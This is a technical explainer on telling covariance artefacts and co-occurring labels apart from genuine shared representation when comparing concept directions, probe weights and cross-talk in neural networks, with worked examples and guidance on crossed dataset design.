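# Cross-talk between linear concept directions in neural networks: telling covariance artefacts from shared representation

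## Why two unrelated concepts can appear to share a direction

A concept direction is a vector that researchers take to represent a concept inside a neural network, such as politeness, French text or a harmful request. Researchers often compare two concept directions by the angle between them. When the angle is small, they describe the concepts as entangled, meaning that the network supposedly represents both in the same place, so that pushing on one also pushes on the other. But the angle also depends on how the network's internal values vary from input to input, so the directions for two unrelated concepts can have a small angle between them. Researchers hope to use the angle to predict cross-talk, which is a change in one concept's score when only the other concept changes.

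### Directions, probes and cosines

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each position in the text. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, has 4,096 numbers, while one in a toy network might have only two, such as (5, 2). Each activation is a point in a space with one axis for each number.

According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks represent many concepts as directions in activation space. In the standard example, subtracting the word vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector near "queen", as expected if gender is a direction. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis, that some concepts are approximately directions, from a strong version,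 that nearly all are. Braun judges the strong version almost certainly false for current language models, but measuring overlap between concept directions requires only the weak one.

The simplest estimate of a concept direction is the mean-difference direction δ, which is the average activation with the concept present minus the average with it absent. If activations average (5, 2) over polite prompts and (1, 2) over rude ones, then δ = (4, 0) for politeness. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, obtained a "safety direction" by subtracting the average activation over safe prompts from the average over unsafe ones.

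A linear probe is a classifier that scores an activation x as w·x + b, where w is the vector of probe weights and b is a constant. Suppose a positive score means "polite". With w = (1, 0) and b = −3, the activation (5, 2) scores 2 and is classified as polite, while (1, 2) scores −2 and is not. Probe weights can point in a different direction from the mean difference for the same concept. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that the direction representing a feature and the direction that reads it out can be almost at right angles.

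The cosine between two vectors u and v is u·v / (|u||v|). It is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For example, the cosine between (3, 4) and (4, 3) is 24/25, or 0.96. A raw cosine is the cosine between two concept directions in the network's own coordinates.

Covariance describes how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. *Covariance, Whitening, and the SVD* (Feucht, 2026) gives a two-dimensional example of 800 points drawn from a distribution with variances 0.9 and 3.5 and covariance −0.8. The sample estimates are 0.95, 3.43 and −0.88. When plotted, such points form a tilted oval. The variances set its spread along each axis, and the covariance sets the tilt. Within-class covariance counts only the variation among inputs with the same concept labels, while total covariance also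 includes the differences that the concepts produce.

### Why people measure overlap

Steering a model means adding a multiple of a concept direction to its activations while it generates text, which can, for example, make the text more polite or refusals less frequent. Anyone who does this wants to know what else will change. Braun states the common view that if two directions are not orthogonal (at right angles), moving the activation along one also changes the other concept. The thesis cites earlier work by Zou and colleagues, in which steering towards positive sentiment also made models refuse harmful requests less often.

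Developers use the cosine between two directions to decide how to steer a model. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) computed cosines between directions for personality traits, took them as evidence that the traits share a geometric space, and orthogonalised only the pairs with a cosine above 0.5, because orthogonalising every pair had made steering much less effective. If some of those cosines came from something other than shared traits, orthogonalising may have removed the wrong thing. The literature review in *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) reports that combining several steering vectors works when they are nearly orthogonal, so people also use cosines to decide which vectors to combine.

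The overlap between two steering vectors may be a poor guide to how much steering with one affects the other's trait. In *PERSONA* (2026), the vectors for the traits Nervous and Careless had a correlation of +0.601, but steering with the Nervous vector changed the Careless score by only 18% as much as the Nervous score. From geometry alone, we would expect about 60%, though trait scores need not rise in proportion to movement along a vector, and this is only one pair.

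Steering can also have harmful side effects. The benchmark *SteeringSafety* (2025) defines entanglement in terms of behaviour, as how far steering one safety-related behaviour unintentionally shifts others. Of 990 such shifts, 515 were harmful, 343 were beneficial and the rest were zero. The harmful shifts tended to be larger, making up 84.3% of the total squared change.

Cross-talk can affect a monitor even without steering. Tsatsos's probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of a set of benign prompts that sounded harmful. The probes' scores rose with alarming wording as well as with harm.

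### Activations vary unevenly

A cosine treats a step of length 1 the same on every axis. This can mislead when activations vary more in some directions than in others, as they do in many language models. The effective dimension, (tr Σ)² / tr(Σ²), summarizes this unevenness, where Σ is the covariance matrix and tr sums a matrix's diagonal. It equals the number of axes when all directions vary equally, and 1 when a single direction holds all the variance. In *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, Quemy (2026) measured this quantity in six models, under the name participation ratio. GPT-2 small, with 768 coordinates, had an effective dimension of 1.4 at its final layer. Qwen2.5-7B had 19 out of 3,584 at its final layer and only 1.02 in the middle of the network. Pythia-70m had 113 out of 512, with no collapse at any of the layers tested, so the unevenness has to be checked in each model.

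A few coordinates with enormous values account for much of the concentration of variance in a small number of directions. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found activation values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In models with such large values, one or two directions held 50% to 90% of the variance, while models without them needed hundreds. Size is probably not the only cause. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) scaled every activation to length one and found that 30 directions still held 40% to 90% of the variance in six models with around 5,000 coordinates each. However, that study pooled all layers, so some of the variation is between layers rather than within one.

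Activations also often sit far from the origin and all on the same side of it, so any two have a high cosine. This is easy to confuse with the previous effect but is different. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, report an average cosine of 0.997 between randomly sampled vectors from GPT-2. Subtracting the average activation removes the offset, and *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) did so after finding cosines of 0.74 to 0.97 between random pairs in CodeLlama. The offset cancels anyway in a mean-difference direction because both averages contain it, but the effect of uneven variance remains.

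If activations form a cloud ten times as long as it is wide, estimating concept directions from a small sample can make unrelated concepts appear to share a direction. Suppose one concept moves the cloud up by 1 and another moves it sideways by 1. Neither moves it lengthwise, so the true directions are at right angles. The sample averages will be close to the truth across the cloud's width, where activations vary little, but can be far off along its length. If both estimates are off by 2 in the same lengthwise direction, they become (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1), and their cosine is 4/5, or 0.8. If the errors have opposite signs, the cosine is −0.8. Nearly all of the cosine comes from an axis on which neither concept has any effect. Ono and colleagues point out that high-variance directions can also hide real differences by swamping those along low-variance directions.

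Even unrelated weight matrices may overlap more when the data occupy few dimensions. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) therefore includes the spread of the data in its random baseline for comparing matrices.

A high-variance direction may also have little effect on what the model does. Two directions carry 90% of the variance in GPT-2 small's final layer, and Quemy found that removing the variation along them caused almost no loss of function. Nudging activations along the eight highest-variance directions changed the model's output probabilities by 0.12 nats (a unit of difference between probability distributions), compared with 0.56 for random nudges of the same length. GPT-2 is the extreme case, however. At the final layers of the Pythia and Qwen models, the high-variance directions are roughly the functionally important ones, so an overlap along a high-variance direction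 may still affect the output.

### Three causes of spurious overlap

In the needle picture, sampling error causes the apparent overlap. An average is least accurate along the directions where the data vary most, and those directions also dominate the cosine. Tsatsos found the cosine unstable when comparing a base model's safety direction with that of a later model derived from it. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the raw cosine ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 across eight overlapping sets of training prompts. When each coordinate was divided by its standard deviation in the base model, the cosine averaged 0.82, with a 95% interval of ±0.007. Tsatsos attributes the instability to a few coordinates with very large values and does not interpret the raw cosines. This comparison involved a single concept in two models, so it is not a direct test of two concepts in one model. Chance also doesn't explain the whole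 range, because the sets contained different types of prompt and sometimes used different layers. But any two sets shared six of their seven groups of prompts, and a cosine that varies this much between such similar samples is poor evidence of what two directions share.

The errors in two estimates can also be correlated. If both concepts are compared against the same neutral prompts, an error in the average over those prompts enters both mean differences with the same sign and pushes their cosine upward.

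When two concept labels co-occur in the data, their estimated directions overlap at any sample size. In the story dataset of *Stories in Space* (2026), animals and magic are loosely correlated because many of the animal stories have talking animals. Suppose that 80% of animal stories contain magic and 20% of the others do. If the two concepts simply add in the activations, the average animal story differs from the average other story by the animal direction plus 0.6 of the magic direction, and collecting more stories only makes the estimate of that mixture more precise. If 80% of magic stories also contain animals and 20% of the others do, and the true directions are orthogonal and equally long, the two estimated directions have a cosine of 0.88.

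Two unrelated concepts can appear to share a direction because they are correlated in the researcher's dataset. A correlation in the model's training text is different, because the model may have built it into its representation. Braun gives an example from word vectors, where "doctor" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "nurse". Balancing the test data would not necessarily remove that association, and it may be what the researcher wants to find.

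Two concepts can also appear to share a direction because of a nuisance factor, such as prompt length, that varies in the activations but isn't a concept under study. If polite prompts are longer than rude ones, and technical prompts are longer than everyday ones, both mean differences contain the length direction, even if politeness and technicality are independent in the dataset. Cosines do vary with length. In *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, pairs of programming languages whose code differed more in length had lower cosines between their average activations, with absolute rank correlations of 0.24 to 0.49.

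Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, report what looks like a much larger case. They wrote pairs of prompts for six states, including a model's awareness of being evaluated and its confidence in its own ability, and computed a mean difference for each state. A single axis accounted for 68% to 97% of the variation among the six differences, depending on the model, but the probe weights for the same states were nearly orthogonal, with no cosine above 0.25. They attribute the common axis to a shared signal that the prompt has been modified. This explanation is doubtful because both prompts in each published example pair have added framing, so a signal common to both would cancel in the difference. Another factor that differs within the pairs, or a high-variance direction, would also fit the figures.

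Some concepts do share a direction. Braun suggests that sentiment and toxicity may inherently overlap because toxic text usually has negative sentiment. But if every toxic text in a dataset is also negative, the dataset cannot show whether the overlap comes from a shared representation or from co-occurring labels. The overlap counts as genuine entanglement if it affects decoding or steering and remains when the labels are independent and the differences between classes are large relative to the variation within them. Overlap that comes from uneven or correlated variation in the activations is a covariance artefact, and either kind can produce a raw cosine of 0.7.

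### A running example

Take a network with four coordinates and within-class covariance diag(100, 1, 1, 1). The coordinates vary independently, with variance 100 on axis 1 and variance 1 on each of the others. The effective dimension is 103²/10,003, about 1.06, which is close to what Quemy found in the middle layers of the Qwen models. A researcher estimates mean-difference directions δA and δB for two concepts, A and B, and might obtain any of three results. (The letters of the cases have nothing to do with those of the concepts.)

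| | δA | δB | δA·δB | Length of each | Raw cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | (3, 2, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 2, 0) | 9 | √13 | 0.69 |
| Case B | (0, 2, 0, 3) | (0, 0, 2, 3) | 9 | √13 | 0.69 |
| Case C | (3, 2, 0, 3) | (−3, 0, 2, 3) | 0 | √22 | 0 |

In Case A the whole overlap comes from axis 1, and in Case B it comes from axis 4. In Case C a contribution of −9 from axis 1 cancels one of +9 from axis 4. By raw cosine, the pairs in Cases A and B are equally entangled, and the pair in Case C is not entangled at all.

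The difference of 3 on axis 1 could be due to chance. Suppose the researcher used 20 inputs with the concept and 20 without. The standard deviation on axis 1 is √100 = 10, so the standard error of the difference between the two averages is 10·√(1/20 + 1/20) = 3.2, which is larger than the difference itself. Even if the concept had no effect on axis 1, about a third of such samples would show a difference of at least 3 in either direction, assuming roughly normal errors. The standard error on each of the other axes is 0.32. Reducing it to that level on axis 1 would take a hundred times as much data, or 2,000 inputs per class. But more data would not remove a difference caused by co-occurring labels or a nuisance factor, which can produce a stable 3 on any of the four axes.

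## Choosing what to measure: mean differences, probe weights or probe scores

"Overlap" between two concepts can refer to several quantities, and these can disagree completely on the same data. In Case A of the running example, one of them is 0.996 and another is 0.0002. Let wA and wB be the weights of linear probes for concepts A and B, and let Σ be the within-class covariance. A researcher can then compute:

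- the cosine of the mean differences, δA·δB / (|δA||δB|), which compares how the average activation changes when each concept appears;
- the cosine of the probe weights, wA·wB / (|wA||wB|), which compares the two classifiers;
- the score correlation, wAᵀΣwB / √(wAᵀΣwA · wBᵀΣwB), which measures how closely the two probes' scores rise and fall together among inputs with the same labels;
- the cross-talk of A on B, wBᵀδA / wBᵀδB, which is the change in B's score when A appears, as a fraction of the change when B appears.

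Only the cosine of the mean differences can be computed without a probe. The other measures depend on how the researcher obtained the probe weights wA and wB, and two reasonable methods can give very different weights.

### Patterns and filters

A mean difference δ describes how activations change when a concept is present. Probe weights w describe how to combine an activation's coordinates to detect the concept. Haufe and colleagues drew this distinction for brain imaging in 2014, calling a vector like δ a "pattern" and a vector like w a "filter". Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, call δ an encoding direction and w a decoding direction.

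The mean difference δ and the probe weights w differ because the weights are also chosen to reduce noise. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a two-dimensional example. The concept moves activations by 1 along axis 1 and has no effect on axis 2, so δ = (1, 0). Noise moves both axes together. Suppose each axis has variance 1 and the covariance between them is 0.5. If a probe reads only axis 1, its score has variance 1. With w = (1, −0.5), the average scores with and without the concept are still 1 apart, but the variance falls to 0.75, because subtracting half of axis 2 cancels some of the noise on axis 1. The best linear probe therefore gives weight to an axis that the concept does not affect, and it points 27° away from δ.

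Neuroscientists face the same problem when they decode brain recordings. *Envelope reconstruction of speech and music highlights stronger tracking of speech* describes models that reconstruct sound from EEG, and warns that the models' weights may cancel irrelevant correlations in the data rather than represent a neural response.

Multiplying a filter by the covariance turns it back into a pattern, a = Σw. Each coordinate of a is the covariance between that coordinate of the data and the probe's score. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* uses this formula to interpret classifiers of brain connectivity. *Network-level enrichment provides a framework for biological interpretation of machine learning results* computes the pattern as the covariance between each brain connection and the age that a model predicts from all of them. In the two-dimensional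 example, Σ(1, −0.5) = (0.75, 0), which has no weight on axis 2 and points along δ again.

The conversion helps with interpretation but doesn't produce a better classifier. *Linear Modeling of Neurophysiological Responses to Speech and Other Continuous Stimuli* recommends against using the converted model for prediction.

### How a good probe uses the covariance

A probe separates two classes well when their average scores are far apart compared with the spread of scores within each class. The averages differ by wᵀδ, and the variance within a class is wᵀΣw. To find the best weights, maximise (wᵀδ)² / wᵀΣw. Setting the derivative to zero shows that Σw must be a multiple of δ, so up to a scale factor

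w = Σ⁻¹δ.

When the coordinates are uncorrelated, multiplying δ by Σ⁻¹ divides each coordinate of δ by the variance of the activations along that axis. In Case A, δA = (3, 2, 0, 0) and the variances are 100, 1, 1 and 1, so wA = (0.03, 2, 0, 0). The difference is larger on axis 1 than on axis 2, but axis 1 gets a weight of only 0.03 because activations vary so much along it. If the classes are normally distributed and equally common, and concept B doesn't change, using δA as the weights classifies 59% of inputs correctly, while using Σ⁻¹δA classifies 84%.

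The cosine between δA and its own probe weights Σ⁻¹δA is 0.57, which is lower than the 0.69 between the mean differences of the two concepts. A cosine between one concept's mean difference and another's probe weights is therefore hard to interpret.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, built a probe that separates true from false statements in LLaMA-2 language models, using short statements such as "The city of Baghdad is in China". Their "mass-mean" probe takes the mean difference between true and false statements, δ, as its weights. When the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, it uses Σ⁻¹δ instead. Σ is the within-class covariance, computed after subtracting each class's mean, so this version is the same as linear discriminant analysis, which Fisher introduced in 1936.

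Marks and Tegmark proposed mass-mean probing as an alternative to logistic regression, the usual way to train a probe. If a model represents truth along one direction and another feature that varies in the data along a direction not at right angles to it, logistic regression tilts its weights away from the truth direction to reduce interference from the other feature. Marks and Tegmark prove that when both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance Σ, logistic regression converges to Σ⁻¹δ, where δ is the difference between the class means. Mass-mean probing then gives the same classifier, but it also keeps δ as a separate estimate of the direction that represents truth.

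They went back to the plain mean difference for statements from a different dataset. The tilt in Σ⁻¹δ depends on which features vary in the training data, and other features may vary in another dataset. The plain mean difference transferred to new datasets about as accurately as logistic regression on the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter models, but less accurately on the 7-billion-parameter model.

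There is also a mathematical reason to treat δ as the direction that represents the concept. A theorem by Belrose and colleagues, cited by Marks and Tegmark, implies that δ is the only single direction whose removal makes a two-class concept unreadable to every linear probe. Removing the probe weights isn't enough. If we project out wA = (0.03, 2, 0, 0) in Case A, the class averages still differ by about 3 on axis 1, and a new linear probe can classify 56% of inputs correctly.

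### Testing classifier weights against known directions

In image models, researchers often represent a concept by a concept activation vector (CAV), which should point from activations without the concept towards activations with it. Most use the weights of a linear classifier, commonly a support vector machine (SVM), as the CAV. Pahde and colleagues argue that these weights are the wrong vector for many of their uses. They propose a pattern-based CAV, computed by regressing each activation coordinate on the concept label. With two classes, this is the mean difference.

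Classifier weights can diverge from the concept direction even when the noise on different axes is independent. If you multiply one coordinate of every activation by 1,000, the mean difference on that coordinate is also multiplied by 1,000, while the weight from an unpenalised logistic regression is divided by 1,000. The classifier's predictions stay the same, but its weights have turned away from the mean difference. For the same reason, whitening changes the weights and the mean difference differently.

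To test this on real networks, Pahde and colleagues made datasets in which they could add or remove a concept. They put timestamps on 1% of melanoma images in a skin-lesion dataset, brightened 20% of hand X-rays in one age group, and generated synthetic birds whose class depends on a single part, such as a yellow beak. For each image, they took the true concept direction to be the activation with the concept minus the activation without it. In VGG16, an image classifier with 13 convolutional layers, the mean difference had a significantly higher average cosine with the true directions than SVM weights did, at every layer and on all three datasets. The SVM weights were better at separating images with the concept from those without it.

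This comparison favours the mean difference because the "true" direction is also a difference between activations. It confirms that SVM weights don't describe how activations change when the concept appears, but it can't show that this change is the right thing to measure.

Their experiment on removing shortcuts is more informative. A model trained on the timestamped images can learn to treat a timestamp as a sign of melanoma. Pahde and colleagues retrained such models with a penalty on the output's sensitivity to movement along the concept vector, then tested them on images that all had timestamps. The table gives the accuracy on this test. "Best classifier weights" is the highest accuracy among lasso, ridge regression, logistic regression and SVMs.

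| Model | No correction | Best classifier weights | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Vision Transformer | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The mean difference helps a great deal in VGG16, although it lowers accuracy on clean images by two percentage points. It helps much less in the other models and has almost no advantage in the Vision Transformer, the only one with the kind of architecture that language models use. On the brightened X-rays, logistic regression did slightly better than the mean difference in the Vision Transformer, at 0.62 against 0.61. For sticking plasters, an artefact that occurs naturally in the skin-lesion images, every method gave about the same accuracy within each model.

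The choice of vector can also change a conclusion about what a model uses. TCAV measures how often a small step along a concept vector raises the model's score for a class, with 0.5 meaning no consistent effect. In a two-dimensional example, Pahde and colleagues took a classifier with weights (1, −1) and a concept that moves activations along (1, 1), so the concept has no effect on the output. The mean difference gave a sensitivity of zero whatever the direction of the noise. With SVM weights, the sensitivity depended on the noise and could be positive or negative. In the bird dataset, where the models have to rely on the class-defining part, the mean difference gave the maximum departure from 0.5 for VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, while the classifier weights gave smaller departures. For ResNet18, all the vectors gave the maximum.

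Pahde and colleagues also prove that noise unrelated to the concept label doesn't change the expected mean difference, which is an average over many samples. In a single sample, the mean difference can still be far off along noisy axes, such as axis 1 of the running example. Classifier weights are small along such axes, so this error hardly affects them, but they also hide any real effect of the concept there.

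### The four quantities in Case A

The table compares two choices of probe for Case A, using the mean differences themselves as weights, or using Σ⁻¹δ.

| Quantity | Probe weights δ | Probe weights Σ⁻¹δ |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine of mean differences | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Cosine of probe weights | 0.69 | 0.0002 |
| Score correlation | 0.996 | 0.022 |
| Cross-talk of A on B | 0.69 | 0.022 |

With δ as the weights, the two probes are (3, 2, 0, 0) and (3, 0, 2, 0). Their cosine is 9/13, or 0.69. When A appears, B's score changes by δB·δA = 9, and when B appears it changes by δB·δB = 13, so the cross-talk is also 9/13. The score correlation is much higher because it measures variation that has nothing to do with either concept. Axis 1 has a variance of 100 and each probe multiplies it by 3, so it contributes 900 to the variance of each score. The probe's other axis contributes only 4. Both scores are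 almost entirely noise from axis 1, and their correlation is 900/904.

The weights Σ⁻¹δ are (0.03, 2, 0, 0) for A and (0.03, 0, 2, 0) for B, and their cosine is 0.0009/4.0009, or 0.0002. B's score rises by 0.03 × 3 = 0.09 when A appears and by 4.09 when B appears, so the cross-talk is 0.09/4.09, or 0.022. The correlation between the two scores is also 0.022.

These last two figures agree because A and B are equally easy to detect in Case A. In general, the cross-talk of A on B can differ from that of B on A, unlike their correlation. If A's mean difference were twice as long, at (6, 4, 0, 0), the cross-talk of A on B with δ as the weights would double to 1.38, so A would raise B's score more than B itself does. The cross-talk of B on A would halve to 0.35. Both cosines would stay at 0.69, so neither would show that A disturbs B's score far more than B disturbs A's.

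The cosine of the probe weights also depends on how the probes are trained. Researchers usually add a penalty that discourages large weights. In the simplest case, a penalty of strength λ changes the weights from Σ⁻¹δ to (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ, where I is the identity matrix, and a very strong penalty turns the weights towards δ. In Case A, λ = 100 raises the cosine of the probe weights from 0.0002 to 0.36, although the network and the data are unchanged. Multiplying these penalised weights by Σ doesn't recover the mean differences. It gives (1.5, 0.02, 0, 0) for A and (1.5, 0, 0.02, 0) for B, with a cosine of 0.9998. Computing δ directly is safer if the data are available.

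Rescaling the coordinates can also change the cosine between probe weights. Like many researchers, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) scale each coordinate to unit variance before fitting their logistic regression probes in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*. In Case A, the same two Σ⁻¹δ probes have a cosine of 0.022 when we write their weights in the rescaled coordinates, a hundred times their cosine in the original coordinates.

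### Which quantity answers which question

Someone who uses a probe to monitor a model wants to know whether an unrelated concept will trigger it. The formula for this cross-talk should use the weights of the probe that is running. In Case A, a monitor for B with δB as its weights would respond to A 69% as strongly as to B, while one with Σ⁻¹δB would respond about 2% as strongly. If two monitors run together, the correlation between their scores also matters. At 0.996, both scores are nearly the same measurement of axis 1, so their agreement adds little evidence.

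Steering by adding δA to an activation also changes the score of B's probe by wBᵀδA, so cross-talk is again the natural quantity to compute. The cross-talk of 0.022 shows that a probe can read B with almost no interference from A. It doesn't show that the network reads B this way, because the later layers don't use the researcher's probe. If they read B mostly from axis 3, which δA leaves unchanged, adding δA may have little effect on what they read, but if they read B from axis 1, the effect could be large.

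The choice of steering vector is a separate question. In Marks and Tegmark's experiments on the 13-billion-parameter model, adding a mean difference changed the model's true-or-false judgements much more than adding logistic regression weights. Bajwa and Poesio found that mean differences also steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct better for deception and for awareness of high stakes, but that probe weights worked better for sycophancy. When steering with probe A's weights, the effect on probe B's score depends on wBᵀwA, so this is one of the few practical questions for which the cosine between probe weights is useful.

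The cosine of the mean differences comes closest to describing how a network represents two concepts, because it compares how each concept changes the activations. If the differences of 3 on axis 1 are real, A and B move the activations in similar directions, and the cosine of 0.69 is a fair description even though good probes can tell the concepts apart. If sampling error produced those differences, 0.69 describes only the sample. Low cross-talk between the Σ⁻¹δ probes is compatible with either explanation, because those probes give axis 1 almost no weight.

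Doumanoglou and colleagues note that many studies don't distinguish encoding directions from decoding directions, and use decoding directions where encoding directions would fit better. The distinction may explain one result from the metacognition study by Li and colleagues, in which the mean differences for six states lay mostly along a common axis while the probe weights for the same states were nearly orthogonal. These findings are compatible, since a single high-variance axis produces the same combination in Case A. The states would seem entangled to a reader who saw only the mean differences, and separate to one who saw only the probe weights.

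A paper that reports an overlap should therefore state the quantity measured and the method used to estimate the vectors, including any rescaling and penalty. For a score correlation, it should also state which covariance was used. The correlation of 0.022 in Case A uses the within-class covariance. If we instead correlate the scores over all inputs, with each concept present in half of them independently of the other, the correlation rises to 0.033 because each probe responds slightly to the other concept.

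## Building the data so that co-occurring concepts are not mistaken for shared ones

Co-occurring labels, like those for animals and magic in the story dataset, distort cosines, probe weights and cross-talk, and statistical corrections afterwards can't fully fix this. When two concepts always occur together, we can measure only their combined effect, and no calculation can divide it between them. It is safest to build a dataset in which the two labels are independent.

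### How much of B ends up in A's direction

Suppose the effects of the two concepts simply add, so that A moves activations by δA whether or not B is present, and B moves them by δB whether or not A is. The average over inputs with A then includes δB multiplied by the share of those inputs that also have B. The average over inputs without A includes δB multiplied by a different share. Subtracting the averages gives

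δA(estimated) = δA + [P(B given A) − P(B given not A)]·δB.

Suppose the true directions in the running example's network are δA = (0, 2, 0, 0) and δB = (0, 0, 2, 0), which are orthogonal and equally long. If 80% of inputs with A contain B, against 20% of those without A, the estimate of δA becomes (0, 2, 1.2, 0). Its cosine with the true δB, which a researcher could estimate from other data where A and B are independent, is 1.2/√5.44, or 0.51. If the researcher estimates both directions from the same data and each concept is present in half of it, the estimate of δB becomes (0, 1.2, 2, 0) and the cosine between the two estimates is 0.88, as it was for the animal and magic stories. Even with a milder association, 60% against 40%, the cosine between the two estimates is 0.38.

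The two estimates need not be contaminated equally. If only 10% of inputs have A, and B is still present in 80% of those and 20% of the rest, the estimate of δA again includes 0.6 of δB, but the estimate of δB includes only 0.28 of δA.

The later steps of the analysis would not catch this error. Whitening by the within-class covariance leaves the cosine at 0.88, because both differences lie on axes with variance 1. The best linear probe for A also gives weight to B's axis, because B helps to predict A in these data. Shuffling the labels removes the association between A and B, so an overlap caused by that association looks significant unless the researcher shuffles A's labels separately among inputs with B and inputs without it.

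In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) generated three sets of images of coloured, textured shapes, with a stronger association between red and triangles in each successive set. When every combination was equally likely, the directions for "red" and "triangle" had no positive association. When triangles were the only red shapes, the cosine between the directions was slightly positive. When all triangles were red and all red shapes were triangles, it was close to the cosine between repeated estimates of a single concept. However, they trained a separate network on each set, so the networks may also have learned to represent the two concepts together.

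### Crossing the two concepts

A crossed design has inputs for all four combinations of the concepts. For politeness (A) and technicality (B), these are polite technical prompts, polite everyday prompts, rude technical prompts and rude everyday prompts. Let m(AB), m(A), m(B) and m(0) be the average activations over inputs with both concepts, only A, only B and neither. Then

δA = ½[m(AB) − m(B)] + ½[m(A) − m(0)]

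δB = ½[m(AB) − m(A)] + ½[m(B) − m(0)].

Each bracket in δA compares inputs with the same label for B, so B's effect cancels. The two brackets should also be roughly equal. If politeness moves activations differently in technical and everyday prompts, the effects don't simply add, and δA averages two different directions.

Lu (2026) used this design in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* to test what "truth" probes detect. A language model usually believes its correct answers and doubts its wrong ones, so a direction computed from correct and wrong answers may represent the model's belief. Lu therefore grouped answers by both whether they were correct and whether the model endorsed them. The difference between "correct and endorsed" and "wrong and rejected" is exactly the sum of the correctness direction and the self-judgement direction. A probe for correctness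 should score correct but rejected answers above wrong but endorsed ones. Directions computed from correctness labels alone did the opposite in all eight tests in which Lu took the direction from mathematics questions and applied it to questions about films, or the reverse. The separated self-judgement direction carried over between subjects in all four models tested, while the correctness direction did not. These results come from answers on which the model was confident in its judgement, so they don't show how often such conflicts occur in ordinary use.

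The four groups should be equal in size. If 100 inputs are split with 40 in each of the two common groups and 10 in each of the two rare ones, the formulas above still give the right directions on average, but the standard error is 25% larger than with 25 inputs per group. With groups of 49, 49, 1 and 1, it is 3.6 times as large. Unequal groups also make the errors in δA and δB correlated. The correlation is −0.6 in the 40/10/10/40 case, so noise on a high-variance axis tends to push the cosine down, whereas the label association that the design was meant to remove pushes it up.

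Apart from the concept itself, the groups should match in everything that could affect activations, including topic, length and format. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately left topic unmatched, computing steering directions for ten concepts from data in which about 90% of the examples came from one cluster of topics. A direction based on average activations had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, and its steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Subtracting the known topic component brought the score back up to 0.583. This correction needs topic labels, and it would remove any part of the concept that really lies along the topic direction.

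Researchers can match topics by writing each prompt in all four versions, for instance a complaint about a late delivery that is polite or rude, and technical or everyday. The topic then cancels out within each set of four. Rude versions may still be shorter, so researchers should compare average length across the groups and rewrite prompts until the averages match. They can cross format in the same way as a concept. To separate the meaning of a multiple-choice answer from its letter and position, *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) combines six assignments of meanings to options, three sets of identifiers (such as A/B/C and 1/2/3) and six row orders, for 108 conditions.

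Finally, each direction needs its own inputs, because a shared neutral group puts the same error into both estimates. In the running example, with 20 inputs per group, that error adds 100/20 = 5 to δA·δB on average, from axis 1 alone, while the squared length of each true direction is only 4. In a crossed design, a researcher can divide each of the four groups at random and estimate δA from one half and δB from the other. All versions of a prompt should go into the same half, or the two estimates can still share errors from its topic.

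### When a combination is rare or impossible

If a combination is rare, a researcher can search for examples or generate them. Lu had the models answer each question eight times and kept the questions with at least one correct and one wrong answer. This produced between 249 and 2,146 conflicting cases for each model and subject. A researcher can also discard inputs from the common combinations until the labels are balanced, which loses data but doesn't require new examples.

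Sometimes the data contain no examples of a particular combination of concepts. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) wanted to test a model that predicts age from brain scans, using a test set in which employment status was unrelated to age. They couldn't build one because the youngest age groups contained no retired people. Researchers can then restrict the comparison to the range where all combinations occur, such as the ages at which some people have retired and others haven't.

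Three of the four combinations of two concepts are enough to estimate both directions if the concepts' effects add. For example, if a collection has no toxic texts with positive sentiment, the toxicity direction can come from comparing toxic with non-toxic texts that are all negative, and the sentiment direction from comparing negative with positive texts that are all non-toxic. The data can't show whether the effects add, because that test needs the missing group. The non-toxic negative texts also enter the two comparisons with opposite signs, which lowers the cosine between the directions unless the researcher uses different texts for each comparison.

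Mutually exclusive concepts create a different problem, because the labels alone can give their directions a negative cosine. Suppose every shape is red, green or blue, and the average activations for the colours are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Subtracting the average of the other two colours gives (1, −½, −½) for red and (−½, 1, −½) for green. These directions have a cosine of −0.5, although the colour averages are at right angles. Nicolson and colleagues often found negative cosines between such concepts and suggest that the network had encoded their incompatibility, but the labels could also explain the result. Comparing red and green shapes with separate sets of colourless shapes would avoid this effect. Doumanoglou and colleagues suggest estimating each direction only from inputs that contain the concept, using differences in how strongly it is present.

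### Making correlated directions orthogonal

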